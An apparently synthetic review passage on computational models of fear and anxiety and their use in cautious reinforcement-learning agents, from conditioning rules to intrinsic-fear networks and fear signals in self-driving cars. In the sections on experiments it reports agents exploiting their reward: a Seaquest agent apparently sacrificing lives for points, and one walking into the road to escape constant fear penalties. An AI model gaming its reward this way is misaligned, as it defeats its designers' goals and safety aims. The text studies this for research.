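# Computational models of fear and anxiety and their use for cautious artificial agents

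## Fear, anxiety and learning from reward: the basic ideas

Computational models of fear and anxiety are mathematical descriptions of how people and animals predict danger, decide what to do about it and plan around it. They belong to computational psychiatry, a young field that looks for the origins of mental disorder in how the brain learns and makes decisions. Many of the models use reinforcement learning, a theory of how an agent (anything that acts and can learn from the results) improves its behaviour through reward and punishment. Engineers use the same theory to train robots and software, and some work on safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent must learn a task without damaging itself or its surroundings. Fear and anxiety help to keep animals alive, so they are an obvious source of ideas for making machines careful. But in excess they ruin lives, and an engineer who copies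 them has to ask whether the resulting machine will still do its job.

Psychiatrists had already borrowed mathematics from engineers when Schulz and Dayan (2020), in *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*, proposed applying the resulting insights to machines. They argued that people decide badly largely because deciding well in an uncertain, changing world takes more computation than anyone has, so every decision-maker relies on shortcuts that sometimes fail. Machines face the same difficulty, so what psychiatrists know about human failures should help with machine failures too. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, compared methods from engineering and neuroscience. In their view, engineering has a better developed account of what a cautious agent should aim for, while neuroscience has richer evidence on how to keep an agent safe while it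 is still learning. Their paper is a review and reports no new experiments, so the strength of each match it draws between an algorithm and a form of anxiety depends on the studies it cites.

### How near and how certain the threat is

Psychologists commonly distinguish fear, the response to a present or clearly signalled threat, from anxiety, the response to a possible, distant or uncertain one. Yamamori and Robinson (2023), in *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, point out that both are useful but do harm when they are excessive or out of place. A classic experiment described in *Modeling Trait Anxiety* (Raymond, Steele and Seriès, 2017) shows the difference between fear and anxiety in rats. The smell of a cat made them stop what they were doing and assess the risk, whereas an actual cat made them freeze or run for their burrows. Anti-anxiety drugs changed the response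 to the smell much more than the response to the cat.

The smell and the cat are two points on a scale that researchers call the threat-imminence (or predatory imminence) continuum. Hoffman, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *Anxiety, fear, panic*, explain that an animal's defence depends on its spatial, temporal or psychological distance from contact with the threat. Before any encounter, the animal is watchful in places where it has met danger. Once it detects a predator, it freezes. *Electrocortical and Physiological Correlates of Memory and Attention*, a 2026 study of threat anticipation, reports that the heart also slows at this stage and attention fixes on the threat. At the point of contact, a rodent suddenly flees or starts jumping. Hoffman and colleagues match these stages to anxiety, fear and panic.

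Experimenters can make people anxious by telling them that a painful electric shock may come at any moment, even if few shocks follow. Even this mild anxiety makes volunteers better at detecting threats, but it also distracts them from their task.

Fear and anxiety differ in what triggers them and in what the animal does, but it is safer not to assume that each has its own brain system. Some influential theories assign fear to the central nucleus of the amygdala and anxiety to a neighbouring region, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis. Didier, Grogans and colleagues (2025), in *Fear, anxiety, and the extended amygdala*, tested this on brain scans of 295 adults. Participants waited for an unpleasant event while seeing either a countdown to it or a string of random numbers that gave no information about its timing. They were more distressed when they didn't know the timing, but the two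 regions responded alike in both conditions. Only about half of the participants showed the pattern that the two-system theory predicts, which is what chance would give. The timing of brain activity may still differ between fear and anxiety. *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments*, a study of 220 adults, found sustained activity in one common circuit while a threat was distant and uncertain, and short bursts just before a certain one.

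The models describe behaviour and the computations that could produce it, so the words "fear" and "anxiety" imply nothing about feelings here. LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, argues that humans inherited from other animals a circuit for detecting threats and defending against them, and that felt fear is a separate product of the cortex. The models can be used without accepting all of this view. Schulz and Dayan likewise consider only bad decisions, not emotions.

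### An agent that learns from reward

Take a rat at the mouth of its burrow. Its situation is a state, s. It can stay in or go out, and these are its actions, a. After each action it finds itself in a new state and receives a reward, r, a number that is positive for food and negative for pain. What the rat is after is the return, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

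G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a meal worth 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. Yamamori and Robinson represent fear as a negative V, which is an expectation of harm.

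The agent does not know these values at the start and has to learn them. The standard way is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. After every step the agent works out a prediction error, δ (delta), the difference between what it expected and what it now has reason to expect, and then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ηδ

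Here s′ is the new state, "max" picks out the value of the best action available there, and the learning rate η (eta) sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose the rat values going out at 2. It goes out and treads on a thorn, so r = −1. From there it can carry on to some food, which it values at 5, or turn back, which it values at 0. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.2, the prediction error is −1 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 1.5, and the value of going out becomes 2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.3. The value rises despite the injury because the thorn and the discounted value of the food add up to 3.5, which is more than the original estimate of 2. If the injury had been worse, with r = −4, the error would have been −1.5 and the value would have dropped to 1.7. Using "max" in the update assumes that the rat will take the best possible action from the next state onwards.

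An agent also needs a rule for turning values into choices. A common one, softmax, makes actions with higher values more likely without ruling out the others. A parameter called the temperature controls how strongly it favors the better actions, and a lower temperature favors them more. If going out has a value of 2.3 and staying in has a value of 1.3, a rat with a temperature of 1 goes out about 73% of the time, and one with a temperature of 0.25 about 98% of the time. The rest of the time the rat explores by choosing the action that seems worse, which lets it find out if it has misjudged that action.

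Q-learning is "model-free": the agent stores its estimates but doesn't learn how one state leads to another. A "model-based" agent does learn this, so it can simulate a course of action before taking it. It adapts faster when something changes, but needs more computation. There is some reason to think brains do both. Neuroscientists have also long linked short bursts of dopamine to prediction errors about reward, which is partly why these equations appeal to people who study real animals.

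### Why the best average can be dangerous

The first difficulty is that reward and punishment are measured on a single scale, so a large enough gain cancels any harm. This is reasonable for a thorn, but less so for a harm that is rare and very large, because its low probability gives it very little weight in the average. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example by Heger in which an agent can choose between two policies. The first yields 311 points on average and the second 310, leaving aside a small term common to both. In the worst case, the first yields 44 points and the second still yields 310. An agent that maximises average return chooses the first policy, which gains it one point on average but risks a return more than 250 points lower.

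Other harms cannot sensibly be weighed against reward. Mahajan and Seymour begin their review by observing that learning from experience means making mistakes, and that some mistakes end the learning. A Q-learner learns that a cliff is bad by going over it. An engineer can reset a simulator, but the fall would destroy a real robot or kill an animal. They suggest that an agent may trade some harms against reward, but that others, such as severe tissue damage, are better treated as limits. Engineers can implement such a limit by tallying harm separately and maximising return while keeping the tally below a ceiling. The ceiling usually applies to the expected harm, so it still allows a rare disaster.

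Exploration adds to the danger. García and Fernández observe that most exploration methods do not account for risk. These methods are designed to cover the unknown efficiently, and a random step is as likely near the edge of a cliff as anywhere else.

### Two ways to make a learner cautious

García and Fernández divide the remedies into those that change what the agent optimises and those that keep its goal but change how it explores.

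The objective can be changed in several ways so that the agent no longer pursues plain average return. Heger judged each policy by its worst outcome, which in his example selects the policy that always brings in 310. Other methods subtract a penalty for variable returns, average over only the worst fraction of outcomes (conditional value at risk, or CVaR), or impose the ceiling on costs.

Engineers usually change how an agent explores by giving it some knowledge before it starts, or a teacher to consult while it learns. The winning entry in the helicopter task of a 2009 reinforcement-learning competition began with neural networks that copied the flying of error-free teachers, so it did not have to learn what causes crashes by crashing. Engineers can also steer the agent away from places where its predictions have been poor. Animals have their own versions of these methods. Mahajan and Seymour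 interpret neophobia, the fear of new things, as a low starting value for anything unfamiliar. They put Pavlovian biases, which are automatic responses such as drawing back from a predicted harm, in the same class.

The classes overlap, as García and Fernández acknowledge, because an agent with a different objective will also explore differently. But they fail in different ways. Mahajan and Seymour describe changing the objective as solving an approximate problem correctly, and changing exploration as solving the correct problem approximately. Methods that change the objective are easier to analyse, but many of them need information that is hard to get, such as the full range of possible returns. Built-in exploration habits require few resources, but they can be wrong for the agent's environment.

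### Three ways for caution to go wrong

That contrast comes from psychiatry. In *Decision-Theoretic Psychiatry*, Huys, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2015) traced bad decisions to three sources. A person may solve the wrong problem, solve the right problem with faulty mental processes, or solve it correctly but from experience of an unfortunate environment.

Schulz and Dayan apply all three to machines as well as people. A person preoccupied with some catastrophe may treat avoiding it as the whole problem, and caution that looks absurd to everyone else is the right answer to that problem. Someone with ordinary aims can still go wrong by taking a shortcut, such as repeating an action out of habit after experience has shown that it no longer works. Their example for the environment is a child who grows up where promised treats fail to arrive and sensibly learns to take what is there. After moving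 to a reliable home, the child may keep grabbing and so never discover that waiting is now worthwhile.

Hoffman and colleagues produced something similar in mice, though they did not describe it in these terms. They gave some mice ten unpredictable shocks in an hour. A day or two later, every mouse received a single shock in a different chamber. When the mice returned to that chamber the following day, those that had received the earlier ten shocks froze more than the others. Such learning would be useful in a dangerous world, but in a laboratory where the shocks have stopped, the extra freezing only wastes time.

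The same behaviour can fit more than one of these faults. Schulz and Dayan mention an experiment in which a food cup moved away from chicks at twice the speed of their approach, and came towards them if they walked away. Chicks automatically approach food, which is the wrong response in this apparatus. Schulz and Dayan count this as a case of the wrong environment, whereas Mahajan and Seymour treat automatic tendencies of this kind as approximate solutions. Both descriptions seem fair. The distinction matters mainly when someone has to repair the agent, since a mistaken aim calls for a new objective, a poor shortcut for different settings, and a misleading history for new experience. New experience is hard to get, because an agent that avoids a place collects no evidence that the place has become safe. Mahajan and Seymour list the unlearning of such obsolete avoidance among the field's open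 questions.

### Counting both costs

Too much caution can disable a machine. Schulz and Dayan describe "cautious control" algorithms, which act less as their uncertainty rises. At high uncertainty they may stop acting and therefore learning, so the uncertainty never falls. Automated trading programs have done something similar, withdrawing from financial markets when buying and selling rose sharply, which made the market's swings worse.

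A fair test of a cautious agent counts both the harm it suffers and the reward it forgoes. If only injuries counted, a rat that never left its burrow would seem safest, even though it would eventually starve. Suppose a trip brings food worth 3, and one trip in a hundred ends in an injury with a harm of 100. The expected harm is 1 per trip, so a rat that stays in gives up 3 to avoid 1. This is over-avoidance, which means giving up more reward than the harm it prevents. If one trip in twenty ended in such an injury, the expected harm would be 5 and the rat should stay in. If the danger is death, it may be impossible to put a number on the harm, and it is better to set an acceptable risk and then choose the behaviour within it that brings in the most food.

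Staying safe normally means giving up some reward. Mahajan and Seymour call this the safety-efficiency trade-off, and they cite theoretical work in which stricter safety constraints make agents learn about rewards more slowly. The right amount of reward to give up also depends on need. They describe research in which hunger and thirst suppressed lasting pain in injured animals, which leaves a starving animal freer to look for food instead of nursing its wound.

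The calculation has to use the agent's true objective and the real dangers, not the agent's own estimates, because an agent that greatly overrates a danger will judge its avoidance worthwhile. This is a serious obstacle with people. Raymond and colleagues note that there is no objective rule for when anxiety is appropriate, since that depends on what a person has learned about danger over a lifetime. But an engineer who wrote the task and built the simulator can look up how often the hawk comes.

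## Predicting danger

Much of an animal's defence depends on recognising the signs that come before a threat. Psychologists use Pavlovian fear conditioning to study how animals learn these signs. An experimenter plays a tone and follows it with a mild electric shock, and after a few pairings the tone alone makes a rat freeze or a volunteer's hands sweat. Neither can prevent the shock, so the experiment shows what they predict separately from what they decide to do about it.

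### Learning that a tone means a shock

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known model of conditioning in 1972. It works like Q-learning without the actions or the later states:

δ = o − V

V ← V + ηδ

V is the outcome the animal predicts when it hears the tone, o is the outcome that follows, and η is the learning rate, as before. When an experiment involves no rewards, researchers often code a shock as 1 and no shock as 0, so here a higher V means a stronger expectation of harm.

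With a learning rate of 0.3, the first shock produces an error of 1 and raises the prediction V from 0 to 0.30. The second produces an error of 0.70 and raises V to 0.51, and the third raises it to 0.66. Each shock is less surprising than the last, so it changes the prediction less. If the fourth tone brings no shock, the error is −0.66 and V drops to 0.46.

The model has some physiological support. Yamamori and Robinson cite studies in which people's sweating rose and fell with V, and others in which activity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, followed δ. But V is a single number and omits much of the animal's history. A rat with a V of 0.46 may have had three shocks and one safe trial, or it may have heard the tone for months and received a shock about half the time. The first rat should change its prediction faster than the second, but with a fixed learning rate both change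 at the same speed.

### Learning faster after surprises

John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that animals learn faster about a cue when its consequences have recently surprised them. Researchers now usually combine this idea with the Rescorla–Wagner rule. They replace the fixed learning rate with a changing one, α, called the associability of the cue:

V ← V + αδ

α ← κ|δ| + (1 − κ)α

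Here |δ| is the size of the error, ignoring its sign, and κ (kappa) sets how quickly associability follows recent errors. If α and κ both start at 0.3, V now rises to 0.30, 0.66 and 0.85 over the three shocks, then falls to 0.43 after the safe trial. Associability rises to 0.57 after the second shock, falls to 0.50 after the third as the shocks become predictable, and rises to 0.61 when the expected shock doesn't come. This animal is more afraid than the first one after three shocks, but less afraid than it after the safe trial.

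According to Yamamori and Robinson, such hybrid models typically explain human behaviour better than a fixed learning rate does. Changes in associability match activity in the amygdala, and animals with an inactivated amygdala behave as though they can't adjust their learning rate properly. The link between sensitivity to surprise and anxiety is inconsistent. Among combat veterans, those with worse symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had a higher κ, but a study of social anxiety found the opposite. Researchers can also fit separate learning rates for harmful and safe outcomes, which is useful because some anxious people learn more slowly from safe ones. Associability can also indicate how far to trust a prediction when choosing what to do.

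### Fear of similar things

No two tones or predators are exactly alike, so a prediction would be of little use if it applied only to the cue that produced it. Animals that learn to fear one tone also respond to tones of similar pitch, and the response weakens as the difference grows. The simplest way to model this is to multiply the old prediction by the new cue's similarity to the trained one. If the trained tone has a V of 0.66 and a new tone has a similarity of 0.5 to it, the new tone starts with a V of 0.33.

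Whether that is too much fear depends on how bad an injury is compared with running away. Suppose an injury is ten times as bad, and running away prevents it. The animal should then run whenever it judges an injury more than 10% likely, so a prediction of 0.33 easily justifies running from a tone it has never heard. Broad generalisation is therefore sensible when the harm is much worse than the escape.

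Generalisation becomes over-avoidance when the shared feature has nothing to do with the danger. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, describes a robot that has associated the colour red with fire and then treats a red car as a threat. Howard attributes such mistakes to exaggerated learning, in which each bad experience leaves too strong an impression. In the model above, the robot could make the same mistake either because its V for fire is too high or because it judges fire and red cars too similar. An engineer could tell these faults apart by testing the robot with both fire and a red car, since a robot with the second fault would avoid the car almost as strongly as the fire.

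### Why fear returns

When the tone keeps sounding without a shock, the fear response fades, which psychologists call extinction. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.3, each safe trial removes 30% of the remaining fear, so ten trials reduce V from 0.66 to below 0.02. The rat should then be almost indistinguishable from one that has never had a shock.

In real animals, however, an extinguished fear can come back. *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* lists three ways this can happen. In renewal, the fear returns when the animal meets the cue somewhere other than where extinction took place. In reinstatement, a reminder such as a mild shock revives it. In spontaneous recovery, it returns after time passes.

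The original memory must therefore have survived. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* explains that extinction gives the cue a second meaning, safety, and that the surroundings help determine which meaning applies. Fear returns where the animal received the shocks, and it tends to return in entirely new places too. So the safety meaning stays tied to the place where extinction happened, while the danger meaning applies more widely. This bias is reasonable for a wild animal, because a needless alarm usually does less harm than a missed predator. But because exposure therapy relies on extinction, a fear that a patient overcomes in the clinic may return at home.

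Latent-cause models are meant to explain when an animal adds a new memory and when it changes an old one. In these models, the animal attributes what it observes to hidden circumstances, called latent causes. *Misclassification in memory modification in AppNL-G-F knock-in mouse model of Alzheimer's disease* gives the example of a mouse that hears a tone in a chamber and then receives a shock. Each latent cause has its own weights for how strongly the tone and the chamber predict the shock, and the mouse uses Bayes' rule to infer which cause is active. If no earlier cause fits, the mouse can infer a new one.

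A simplified calculation shows how this protects the old memory. Suppose a shock follows 90% of tones under the old cause and 50% under a new one. The mouse considers it 90% likely that the old cause still applies and 10% likely that the new one has replaced it. After two safe trials, the old cause has a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, and the new one has a weight of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The new cause is now almost three times as likely, so the mouse attributes the safe trials to it and leaves the old memory unchanged. If one of the two trials had included a shock, the weights would have been 0.081 for the old cause and 0.025 for the new one. The mouse would have kept the old cause and lowered its estimate of how often shocks follow the tone.

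If this is right, phasing the shocks out should work better than stopping them suddenly. Two sets of experiments support this prediction. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* reports that making the shocks progressively rarer during extinction prevented fear from returning, either with time or after a reminder. Stopping the shocks at once did not prevent its return, and neither did making them progressively more frequent. In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, rats received shocks that grew weaker instead of rarer, and they too showed less return of fear. The benefit disappeared when the weaker shocks came in a jumbled order, when the shock dropped straight to its weakest level, or when the gradual reduction took place in a different setting or several days later. Any of these changes could lead an animal to infer a new cause.

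The evidence from people is less consistent. Yamamori and Robinson cite a study in which people who were more inclined to form new safety memories were more likely to become afraid again later. But among people with PTSD, those who re-experienced their trauma more were less inclined to form such memories, so something else must also affect which memory comes back.

### Intrinsic fear

Persistent fears can be useful, even though they look like a defect, because a learner without them can forget past dangers. In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates the Q-values because most real tasks have too many states to list in a table. The network usually trains on random samples from a replay buffer, which stores the agent's recent experience. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) showed that such an agent forgets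 the disasters it has experienced.

Once the agent has learned to keep away from a cliff, its new experience no longer contains falls. The old falls drop out of the buffer, and training on other states gradually changes the network's values for the cliff edge. Eventually the agent walks over the edge again and has to relearn to avoid it. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember to avoid them. A heavier punishment doesn't help, because its record drops out of the buffer along with the fall. Even if the buffer kept everything, falls would make up an ever smaller share of it.

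Their remedy, developed between 2016 and 2018, was to give the agent a second network, a fear model F, with its own memory. The programmer only has to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened and choose a fear radius k, the number of steps before a catastrophe that count as dangerous. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the program stores the last k states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode in a safe buffer. After every step, it trains F on a batch drawn half from each buffer, with the danger states labelled 1 and the safe ones 0. It never discards the danger states, which is practical because catastrophes are rare.

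The output of F then lowers the target towards which the agent moves its Q-value. Leaving out the discount factor, the new target is

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ sets how much weight the agent gives to fear. In one experiment, λ was 40 and the maximum reward was 1 per step, so moving to a state with an F of 0.1 carried a penalty of 4, equal to four steps of maximum reward.

F also overestimates the probability of catastrophe, because half of every training batch comes from the danger buffer. Suppose that 1% of the states an agent visits come shortly before a catastrophe, but one particular state is soon followed by a catastrophe 10% of the time. That state will be about eleven times as common among the danger examples as among the safe ones, so F will approach 0.92 for it, although the true probability is 0.1. This overestimate may be useful when the agent has few disasters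 to learn from, but it makes the effective penalty much larger than one would expect from λ.

### What the penalty can cost

Such a penalty could lead the agent away from its original task. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting loss of reward. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that F is accurate, and that the best policy for the original task is in the danger zone with probability at most ε. An agent that does as well as possible under the penalty then loses at most λε in average reward per step.

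The proof is short. Applying the penalty to the original best policy would lower its score by at most λε. The policy that is best under the penalty must score at least that well with the penalty applied, and removing the penalty can only raise its score.

With a λ of 0.5 and an ε of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step, which is negligible. With a λ of 40 and the same ε, the limit rises to 0.4, and if ε were 0.025 it would be 1, which would allow the agent to lose all its reward. The guarantee is therefore strong only if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. That may be true of a delivery robot near a staircase, but it is much less likely for a robot that searches burning buildings, because its work is in the danger zone. The penalty could make that robot abandon its task.

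A second theorem shows that the average loss from errors in F shrinks as the fear model is trained on more examples and grows with λ. Neither theorem guarantees fewer catastrophes, since both concern only how much return the agent gives up.

### How the fearful agents performed

Lipton and colleagues designed a game, Adventure Seeker, to expose the forgetting. A player on a hill moves left or right by a small, slightly random amount. The reward at each step equals the player's position, which runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and going past either end is fatal. The solution is to move right below some position and left above it. An ordinary deep Q-learner soon found a good policy, but with more training it began always moving right and kept falling off. Agents with a fear radius of 5 and a λ of 40 all stopped dying within 14 runs.

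Experiments on Cart-Pole, in which the agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright, showed that the warning has to come early enough. Ordinary agents kept dropping the pole at a constant rate. With a short fear radius, some agents with a fear model survived for millions of steps, but others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, F rose above zero only in the last five moves before a failure, too late to recover, while in the good runs it was often between 0.1 and 0.5. With a radius of 20, the agents with a fear model did far better than ordinary ones. Showing an ordinary agent its past catastrophes more often did not improve it, apparently because it also needed some memory of what led up to them.

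Lipton and colleagues tested the fear model in three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe and using a radius of 5 and a λ of 0.5. Agents with a fear model scored higher in all three games, and in Asteroids they also lost fewer lives. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary agent never scored in the time allowed, but the agent with a fear model learned quickly. In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots fish and must surface for oxygen, the fear model raised the score but left the rate of catastrophes about the same. Enough points can outweigh the fear penalty, and Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way to score more by sacrificing lives.

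None of these experiments tested what happens when a danger goes away. If someone put a fence along the cliff, new visits to the edge would enter the safe buffer, but the old ones would remain in the danger buffer, so F would settle at an intermediate value. The fear model keeps its old memory, as a rat does after extinction, but it has no mechanism for inferring that circumstances have changed. Howard built an agent that moves around a grid and remembers bad experiences as extra costs. It took long detours even when it could see the whole map and a safe route was open, because the remembered costs outweighed everything else in its choice of the next step. Howard doubts that local repairs will remove such habits, and proposes using an evolutionary algorithm to search for the environments in which an agent behaves worst.

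### Fear from a few examples

Another limitation of intrinsic fear is that some catastrophes have to happen before the agent can learn to predict them. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by imitating a parent's warning. Their simulated agent walks along a pavement towards a goal. If it steps into the road, the episode ends without any punishment, so an ordinary learner gets no sign that it has done anything wrong.

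The researchers gave a memory network 38 short sequences in which an agent approached the road and 38 in which it moved elsewhere. The network compared the learner's recent views with these examples and estimated how likely it was that the learner was approaching danger. When the estimate passed a threshold, the learner received a penalty. The higher the threshold, the more closely the learner's views had to match the examples of approaching the road to trigger a penalty. For comparison, the researchers tried a network that estimated danger from single images. All the learners trained for 1,000 episodes of up to 150 steps, and the results are averages over five runs.

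| Agent | Average steps survived | Average task reward | Highest task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Low threshold (0.25) | 129 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| Middle threshold (0.60) | 135 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| High threshold (0.95) | 108 | 0.001 | 0.082 |
| Offline method given a good policy | not applicable | 0.769 | 0.820 |

At the low and middle thresholds, the fearful agent survived 12% and 18% longer than an agent without fear, a good result for a network with so few examples. But none of the fearful agents learned the task. Their best average reward was about 0.001, compared with 0.769 for a method that started from a policy already known to work. An agent can survive all 150 steps just by staying away from the road.

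The agent that feared single images did worst. It received a small penalty nearly all the time, and it learned to walk into the road because that was the quickest way to end the episode and stop the penalties. A constant fear signal can therefore cause dangerous behavior.

Sanchez and colleagues compare the low threshold to generalised anxiety disorder, in which, on one theory, people attach fear to irrelevant features and so feel constantly at risk. The results do not clearly support this comparison, which implies that the low-threshold agent should have been the most cautious and the least successful. The middle threshold gave the longest episodes, although the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The low threshold matched the high one for average reward and, at its best, did better than the middle one. The paper also contradicts itself, describing the low-threshold agent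 in one place as finding the goal consistently and in another as finding it less often.

The comparison may still be a useful hypothesis, but this experiment cannot confirm it, because even the agent without fear earns no reward that over-avoidance could reduce. A better test would start with an agent that reliably reaches the goal and lower the threshold until it no longer does. Over-avoidance would then be measurable as lost reward.

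### Borrowing fear from drivers and mice

Other researchers have taken the fear signal from living creatures. In "Visceral Machines", published in 2019, Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor measured people's pulses while they drove in a simulator. They trained a network to predict the pulse response from the view of the road, and gave the prediction to a simulated car as an additional reward. The car learned faster and had fewer collisions while learning. This method is appealing because a driver's body reacts before a crash, so the signal arrives in time to act on it.

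*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared mice with a reinforcement-learning agent. Eight thirsty mice had to cross an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blasted them with air if it came close. The mice reached the water without being caught 86% of the time, and the agent, in a simulated copy of the arena, managed about 80%. But the mice kept to the walls, often waited near the entrance, and avoided the robot after a single blast, while the agent took direct routes, never waited, and needed several blasts to learn to avoid the robot.

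To make the agent more like a mouse, the researchers multiplied remembered punishments by 200 and added a penalty for situations in which the agent's possible actions differed widely in value. The new agent waited in 32% of its runs, compared with 28% for the mice. It took 13.9 steps per run, while the mice took 14.0 and the original agent took 7.1.

These measurements show that the agent behaved more like a mouse, but not necessarily that it behaved better. In the original task, the reward for reaching the water was 1 and the penalty for capture was 1, so an agent that succeeded 86% of the time would gain 0.72 per trip on average. If the penalty for capture is 200, a trip is worth making only if the agent succeeds more than 99.5% of the time, so an agent with an 86% success rate should stay at home if it can. Han and colleagues note that a high penalty weight can make the agent too cautious,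 while a low one can leave it reckless.

### Fear in self-driving cars

Most of the newest fear models are designed for self-driving cars, and they predict danger by simulating the next few moments. In *Brain-SAD*, Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe a car that predicts how the traffic around it will move and converts the risk of collision into a fear signal. When fear is mild, the car follows a long-term policy that penalizes predicted fear. When fear is strong, it switches to an emergency policy that allows only steering and braking within a safe range. Animals similarly change their defences as a predator gets closer.

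Rong and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. At the busier of two simulated junctions, the emergency policy by itself succeeded in 93.3% of runs with its safety limits and 82.0% without them. The limits also shortened the average trip from 26.4 to 23.3 seconds. Removing the fear cost from the long-term policy reduced its success from 97.3% to 93.6% and did not make the car any faster. However, the car was tested at the same junctions where it trained, and the emergency limits depend partly on a formula for how hard the car must brake, which the designers wrote rather than having the car learn it.

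Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, use a fear signal to decide when a car needs help from an expert. The signal combines the predicted risk of an accident with the uncertainty of that prediction. When it passes a threshold, the expert takes over, and the car learns from what the expert does. The threshold falls as a running average of the car's recent prediction errors rises, so the expert takes over sooner in unfamiliar traffic. This average resembles Pearce and Hall's associability, though here it affects when the car hands over control.

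The fear factor λ also adjusts automatically, rising when average fear is above a target and falling when average fear is below it. This should keep the car from becoming steadily more cautious. But the adjustment depends on predicted danger, so a fear model that overestimates danger will still make the car too cautious.

Hu and colleagues tested the cars on recorded traffic from the company Waymo, altered so that other vehicles behaved more dangerously. A standard reinforcement-learning car crashed in 43.8% of the test scenarios, a car using an earlier fear-based method in 29.0%, and their own car in 13.2%. Their car completed 79.6% of the scenarios, against 46.8% for the standard car, and its average speed was only 5% lower.

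It is harder to tell how much of this is due to fear, because the other two cars had no expert to learn from. Trials with a small wheeled robot give a fairer comparison. The new method reached the goal in all 80 attempts, another method that learns from expert corrections in 70, and the standard learner in 47. The fear signal therefore seems to improve on expert help alone, but by much less than the gap with the standard learner suggests.

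In one of these trials, an obstacle repeatedly cut across the robot's path. The expert usually stopped abruptly. After several rounds of practice, the robot learned to pass behind the obstacle, so it was less cautious than the expert but still didn't hit anything. Hu and colleagues warn that the fear signal may be wrong when sensors fail or a situation is very unusual, and the expert might then take over too late or for no reason.

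## Learning to avoid, and why avoidance persists

A light comes on in a rat's box, and about ten seconds later the rat gets a shock unless it has jumped over a barrier. Rats soon learn to jump, which early psychologists found hard to explain, because nothing happens after a successful jump. Food can reward a rat for pressing a lever, but shocks are absent nearly all the time, so it is unclear how their absence could reward jumping. The obvious answer is that the rat jumps to prevent the shock, but Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) recount in *Avoidance learning* that behaviourism, the dominant school at the time, did not allow an event that had not yet happened to explain behaviour.

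A rat that jumps to avoid a shock seems to learn from the consequences of jumping, since the jump determines whether it gets the shock. An older idea treated avoidance as a reflex like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs, but those dogs received their food whether or not they salivated. A theory of avoidance therefore has to identify which consequence the rat learns from.

### Fear and relief

In 1947 the psychologist Orval Mowrer proposed that the rat jumps to get away from the light and avoids the shock only as a by-product. In his two-factor theory, the rat first learns to fear the light because a shock follows it, which is Pavlovian learning. Jumping then takes the rat away from the light or switches it off, and the drop in fear rewards the jump, which is instrumental learning.

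Lloyd and Dayan's *Safety out of control* (2016) reviews several findings that fit this theory. Animals will learn a new action to produce a signal that has come to mean "no shock", so safety can act as a reward. Drugs that block one type of dopamine receptor leave the fear of a warning signal intact but interfere with learning to avoid the shock. Learning what to fear and learning what to do about it therefore seem to be partly separate, as Mowrer supposed.

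Therapists concluded from the theory that patients should stay in a feared situation until the fear subsides. The theory predicts that leaving while still frightened brings relief, which rewards escape. But Krypotos and colleagues cite studies in which patients improved about equally whether they ended the session with high or low fear.

### Relief as a prediction error

Mowrer's theory closely resembles a standard reinforcement-learning method, the actor-critic. One part of the agent, the critic, learns the value of each state, while another part, the actor, learns how strongly to prefer each action. Both learn from the same prediction error:

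δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is called the temporal-difference error because it compares predictions made at successive moments. Harm counts as negative here, so a feared state has a value below zero.

Suppose a shock is worth −10, the effort of jumping −1 and the safe side of the box 0, and that γ is 1. After enough shocks, the light has a value of −10. When the rat jumps, the error is −1 + 0 − (−10) = 9. The error is positive, even though the rat gained nothing and spent some effort, because the rat expected a shock. This positive error corresponds to Mowrer's relief, and it strengthens the preference for jumping.

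But relief must be counted together with the onset of danger. When the light comes on, the rat passes from a neutral state to one worth −10, which produces an error of −10. This error and the +9 from the escape add up to −1, the effort of the jump. If an engineer rewarded a robot for escaping from danger but did not penalize it for getting into danger, the robot would gain 9 each time and learn to seek danger out. Lloyd and Dayan make the same point about animals, which would develop "masochistic tendencies" if dangerous states did not have a negative value overall.

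In one experiment, a warning signal raised dopamine in part of the striatum on trials where animals went on to avoid the shock, and lowered it on trials where they failed to. This fits the idea that the prospect of safety produces a positive prediction error. But the evidence is mixed, since another study found no reliable difference in dopamine between rats that could stop a shock and rats that could not.

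### Avoidance that outlasts fear

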